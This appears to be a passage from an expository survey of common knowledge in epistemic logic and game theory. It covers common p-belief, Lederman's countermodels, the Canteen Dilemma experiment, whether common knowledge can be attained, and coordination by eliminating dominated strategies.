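A notion that Monderer and Samet proposed in 1989 explains why one message works better than a hundred, which counting levels cannot do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among several notions that require less than common knowledge. Let p be a number between 0 and 1. An agent *p-believes* φ if it assigns φ a probability of at least p. A fact is *common p-belief* if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on.

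Common p-belief again has an equivalent definition without a list. A set F of states is *p-evident* if, at every state in F, everyone assigns F a probability of at least p. Then φ is common p-belief at s exactly when s belongs to a p-evident set in which everyone p-believes φ at every state. Reachability no longer determines whether φ is common p-belief, because agents can p-believe φ even when there is a link to a state where φ is false, if that state is unlikely enough.

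In the version with one message, let F contain only the state in which the message arrived. Player 2 is certain of F there, and player 1 assigns it probability 1 − ε, so game b is common (1 − ε)-belief as soon as the message arrives. In Rubinstein's version, for any set of states in which the game is b, one of the players cannot tell the state with the fewest deliveries from its left-hand neighbour, which is outside the set and more likely. So the set is not even ½-evident, and game b is never common ½-belief, however many messages arrive. Choosing B is a best response only if the other player chooses B with probability at least L/(L + M), which is above one half.

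Monderer and Samet also showed that an equilibrium under common knowledge has an approximate counterpart when the game is very likely to be common p-belief for p close to 1. Common knowledge is thus a good approximation in some situations where nobody has it, but this depends on common p-belief rather than on many levels of knowledge.

### Doubts about rationality

A different reply keeps the unreliable messages and questions what the generals take for granted about each other. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, thinks it obvious that generals who have exchanged seventeen messages could sensibly attack. People in laboratory versions of the problem often do the equivalent after only a few messages. He traces the opposite conclusion to two conditions on each general:

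- *Rationality:* if I attack, I believe that the other general attacks.
- *Transparency:* if I attack, I believe that I attack.

If both generals meet both conditions, and commonly believe that they do, then they attack only if they commonly believe that they are attacking. The proof is the first half of the coordinated attack argument again, since the two conditions together amount to ψ → Eψ. But the implication has to hold at every reachable state and not just at the actual one, which is why common belief in the conditions is necessary. Lederman proves that the conclusion no longer follows if the generals believe each other to be rational only up to some finite level. His countermodel, with the states renamed, is a row in which each state also has links to itself:

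u1 —S— u2 —N— u3 —S— u4 —N— u5 —S— u6

Both generals, North and South, attack at u1 to u4, only North attacks at u5, and neither attacks at u6. At u4 North attacks without believing that South will, because he considers u5 possible. This violates Rationality, but u4 is three links from u1, so at u1 both generals are rational, both believe this, and both believe that both believe it. They attack there without commonly believing that they will. A longer row can put the violation as far from u1 as one likes.

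One could object that stipulating common belief in rationality would bring the impossibility back. Lederman answers that this stipulation would also remove the paradox. The intuition is about what sensible generals could do, and sensible generals need not have common belief that they are all sensible.

Lederman's reply does not contradict Halpern and Moses's theorem. North attacks alone at u5, so premise 2 is false in the model, and a protocol with such a state does not guarantee that the generals attack together. The theorem concerns generals who demand that guarantee, while Lederman's model describes generals who act reasonably and accept that a lone attack would occur somewhere along the row. Any pair that attacks at some states of such a row and not at others must change its behaviour somewhere along it.

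### An experiment with arrival times

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2025), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, looked for that point in people's behaviour. In their game, the Canteen Dilemma, two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. They choose separately between meeting in the canteen and going straight to their offices. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later has to choose the office. The arrival times form a row:

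9:00 — 8:50 — 8:40 — 8:30 — 8:20 — …

Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are in time for coffee, because their colleague arrives by 8:50. But a colleague who arrives at 8:50 must consider it possible that the other person arrives at 9:00. Each earlier arrival time adds one level of mutual knowledge, but no arrival time gives common knowledge.

Players also stated how certain they were that their colleague would choose the same, and the penalties depended on both the choice and the stated certainty. At the highest certainty, a round cost each player one cent if both chose the canteen, two cents if both chose the office, and $9.21 if they chose differently. The only plan that never produces a mismatch is to always go to the office. If one player goes to the canteen when arriving at some time before 9:00, the other must also go there when arriving ten minutes later. The same then applies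 to the first player ten minutes after that, and so on until someone goes to the canteen at 9:00. If both players always go to the office, each keeps $9.80 out of $10 after ten rounds.

The 802 participants were 680 people recruited online, who played up to ten rounds for money, and two classes of 80 and 42 computer science students, who played up to 30 rounds without pay. None of the online pairs came near $9.80. The average player kept $2.36, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished ten rounds with any money left. About half the players who arrived at 8:50 chose the canteen, as did about nine in ten of those who arrived at 8:40. When both players arrived before 8:50, they met in the canteen more than 86 percent of the time, but when at least one arrived at 8:50, the two players made different choices nearly half the time. Players did not choose the safe plan more often in later rounds.

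So the players distinguished sharply between knowing that they were in time themselves and knowing that both were, but much less sharply between deeper levels of knowledge. This alone does not prove that they made a mistake. Someone who arrives at 8:10 and expects the colleague to behave like everybody else does best by choosing the canteen, and a player who insisted on the office would fail to match the colleague on most early mornings. Bolander and colleagues note that the safe plan works only if both players follow it.

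The questions after the game are better evidence. Participants were asked which arrival time would be safe if they could agree on one beforehand. About three quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and fewer than 4 percent correctly answered that no time is safe. Doubts about the colleague's reasoning can't explain this, since the question allows an agreement. 89 percent also said that for someone who arrives at 8:10 it is common knowledge that both are in time, though they may have used the term in its everyday sense.

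Twelve other students played an abstract version with numbered cards and coloured stones, after hearing the rules read aloud. In this version, a player lost everything earned so far after a mismatch. The pattern was much the same. In interviews, only one student doubted from the start that there was a safe number.

Earlier experiments found that people act differently under shared and common knowledge when told which they have. Bolander and colleagues conjecture that people have trouble recognising the difference for themselves. This fits Lederman's view that people do not rely on common knowledge. However, the players often seemed unaware that they were taking a risk, a problem Lederman's generals did not have.

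### Is common knowledge attainable at all?

Bolander and colleagues treat public announcements as a reliable source of common knowledge, but Halpern and Moses argue that, strictly speaking, they are not. If there is any uncertainty about when each agent starts and how long each message takes, a group never gains common knowledge that it lacked at the beginning. The children in the puzzle may take slightly different times to understand their father, so by this standard they never commonly know that one of them is muddy. Halpern and Moses add that one can often reason safely with a simplified model in which everybody hears the father at the same moment.

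Lederman's second argument does not depend on timing. In *Uncommon Knowledge* (2017) he argues that people do not have even an approximation of common knowledge when they look at an object together. As Bozdag and Roy retell his example, two players in a game show face each other across a stage and see a toy sailboat with a mast 100 centimetres tall. The hosts replace it with one whose mast is 300 centimetres tall. Both players should press a button if the second mast is taller. But nobody judges heights exactly. If the mast looks 300 centimetres tall to one player, then for all that player knows it looks 290 to the other, who would consider it possible that it looks 280 to the first. About twenty such steps lead to a state where the mast is no taller than 100 centimetres. So the players lack common knowledge that the second mast is taller, even though this seems entirely public.

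Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, accept this argument but deny that the fact is any less public. They return to Lewis's own definition, which is based on reasons to believe rather than knowledge. The open view of the stage is the state of affairs his definition requires. If the players share standards of reasoning, it gives them reason to believe that the mast is taller, reason to believe that they both have such reason, and so on at every level. The chain of twenty links does not prevent this, because one can have good reason to believe something without ruling out every alternative. A player who cannot rule out that the mast looks 290 centimetres tall to the other need not have any reason to think that it does.

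This seems a good account of what "public" means, but it gives up the operator C_A. Reasons that allow exceptions cannot support premise 2 of the coordinated attack argument. Players with Lewis's kind of common knowledge can act sensibly, though without a guarantee. Lederman's chain also needs appearances that shade into each other, so it is less convincing for a card with a printed number.

*Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information* (Farestam and Gurov, 2025) presents a game about an alarm clock that involves neither unreliable messages nor inexact perception. The clock has no display, so its owner does not know in the morning whether the alarm is on or off. The owner can press "reset", which turns the alarm off, or "toggle", which turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. An AI assistant sees whether the alarm is on but not which button the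 owner presses. Both remember everything they observe.

Suppose the alarm was on and the owner presses reset. Both then know that it is off. But the assistant considers it possible that the owner pressed toggle, in which case the owner would not know whether the alarm was now on or off. A chain of two links therefore leads to a state where the alarm is on. If the owner presses reset again, the shortest such chain has four links. Farestam and Gurov prove that such a chain always exists, however often the owner presses reset, so the two never have common knowledge that the alarm is off.

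If a display let the owner also see whether the alarm was on, both would observe the same fact. No link would then lead to a state where that fact was different, so they would have common knowledge after one press. Whether common knowledge is attainable therefore depends on which states a model counts as possible, and the arguments for general scepticism are arguments for counting very many states as possible.

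### When common knowledge is not enough

Common knowledge may not be enough for agents to coordinate. Suppose two agents each press a left or a right button at the same time, and they win if they press the same one. There is only one starting state, and both know everything about it. They commonly know that they win if both press left or both press right. The formula Ĉ_{1,2}⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X win is true, so unlike the gambling robots in the card game, these agents commonly know how to win. But if each picks a button at random, they lose half the time. Exchanging the buttons' names leaves the rules unchanged, so any method of choice that uses only the rules must select both winning strategies or neither.

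Lewis's answer relies on *salience*, which comes from outside the rules. Following Schelling, he discusses people who lose each other in a department store. If the store has four floors, there are four ways to meet, and trying to predict the other's prediction leads to an endless regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a couple who both go to the coffee bar because they both love cappuccino. The coffee bar is salient because it stands out to each of them and each expects it to stand out to the other. In a *convention*, people follow one of several workable arrangements because they have common knowledge of the game, each other's rationality and their intention to follow that arrangement. This explains why a convention persists better than it explains how the common knowledge arose, and the encyclopedia reports only limited progress on the latter question.

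Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance tried in 2007 to do as much as possible without such help. One of an agent's strategies *dominates* another if it achieves the goal for every combination of the other agents' choices for which the second does, and for at least one more. Agents repeatedly discard dominated strategies, each time comparing only those that remain. A coalition has *joint ability* if every combination of its members' surviving strategies achieves the goal. In Hawke's logic, agents discard only strategies that fail whatever the others do, so they need to reason much less about each other.

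In the carriage example, eliminating dominated actions lets the robots coordinate on one goal but not another. From position 0, they can move the carriage to position 1 only if robot 1 pushes and robot 2 waits. Robot 1 never succeeds by waiting and robot 2 never succeeds by pushing, so each discards one action and the right combination remains. But to hold the carriage at position 0, they must both push or both wait. As in the two-button game, neither action dominates the other, so the robots discard nothing and have no joint ability.

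Liu, Liang and Liu (2023), in *Epistemic JAADL*, add beliefs, which may be false, to an account of this kind. Agents now discard strategies they believe are dominated. If robot 1 mistakes position 0 for position 2, it discards pushing, the only action that could have brought the carriage to position 1. They also show that agents have no joint ability if no agent can win alone and no agent believes one strategy is better than another. This result covers the two buttons.

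They also analyse an example from Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance in which a harder goal is easier to coordinate on. Agent 1 knows that a fact F is true, and agent 2 does not know whether it is. Each agent can do a or a′, and agent 2 sees agent 1's action before acting. The harder goal requires agent 1 to do a and agent 2 to do a′ if F is true, and the reverse if F is false. Agent 2 can then infer whether F is true from agent 1's action and respond correctly. If the goal depends only on agent 2's action, it is easier to satisfy, but agent 1 no longer has a reason to prefer either action, so agent 2 cannot rely on that action as a signal. The agents then lack joint ability, although both believe they have it.

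Elimination therefore works when the rules distinguish the good combination, but gives no answer when the rules are symmetric. That seems correct, since any answer in the symmetric case would have to depend on something outside the rules.

The models of Sierra Miranda and Studer add the strategies the agents are actually using. If agent 2 knows that agent 1 will press left, agent 2 can press left too, and they win. For agent 1 to be confident of this beforehand, it must know that agent 2 knows. This takes two levels of knowledge, as in Hanabi, rather than the endless series that the consensus theorems require, because the winning condition here does not include common knowledge of the result. But a model that assigns agent 1 the strategy of pressing left does not explain why agent 1 presses left. If the agents can talk first, one of them can say "left", which selects a strategy and tells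 the other agent what it is.
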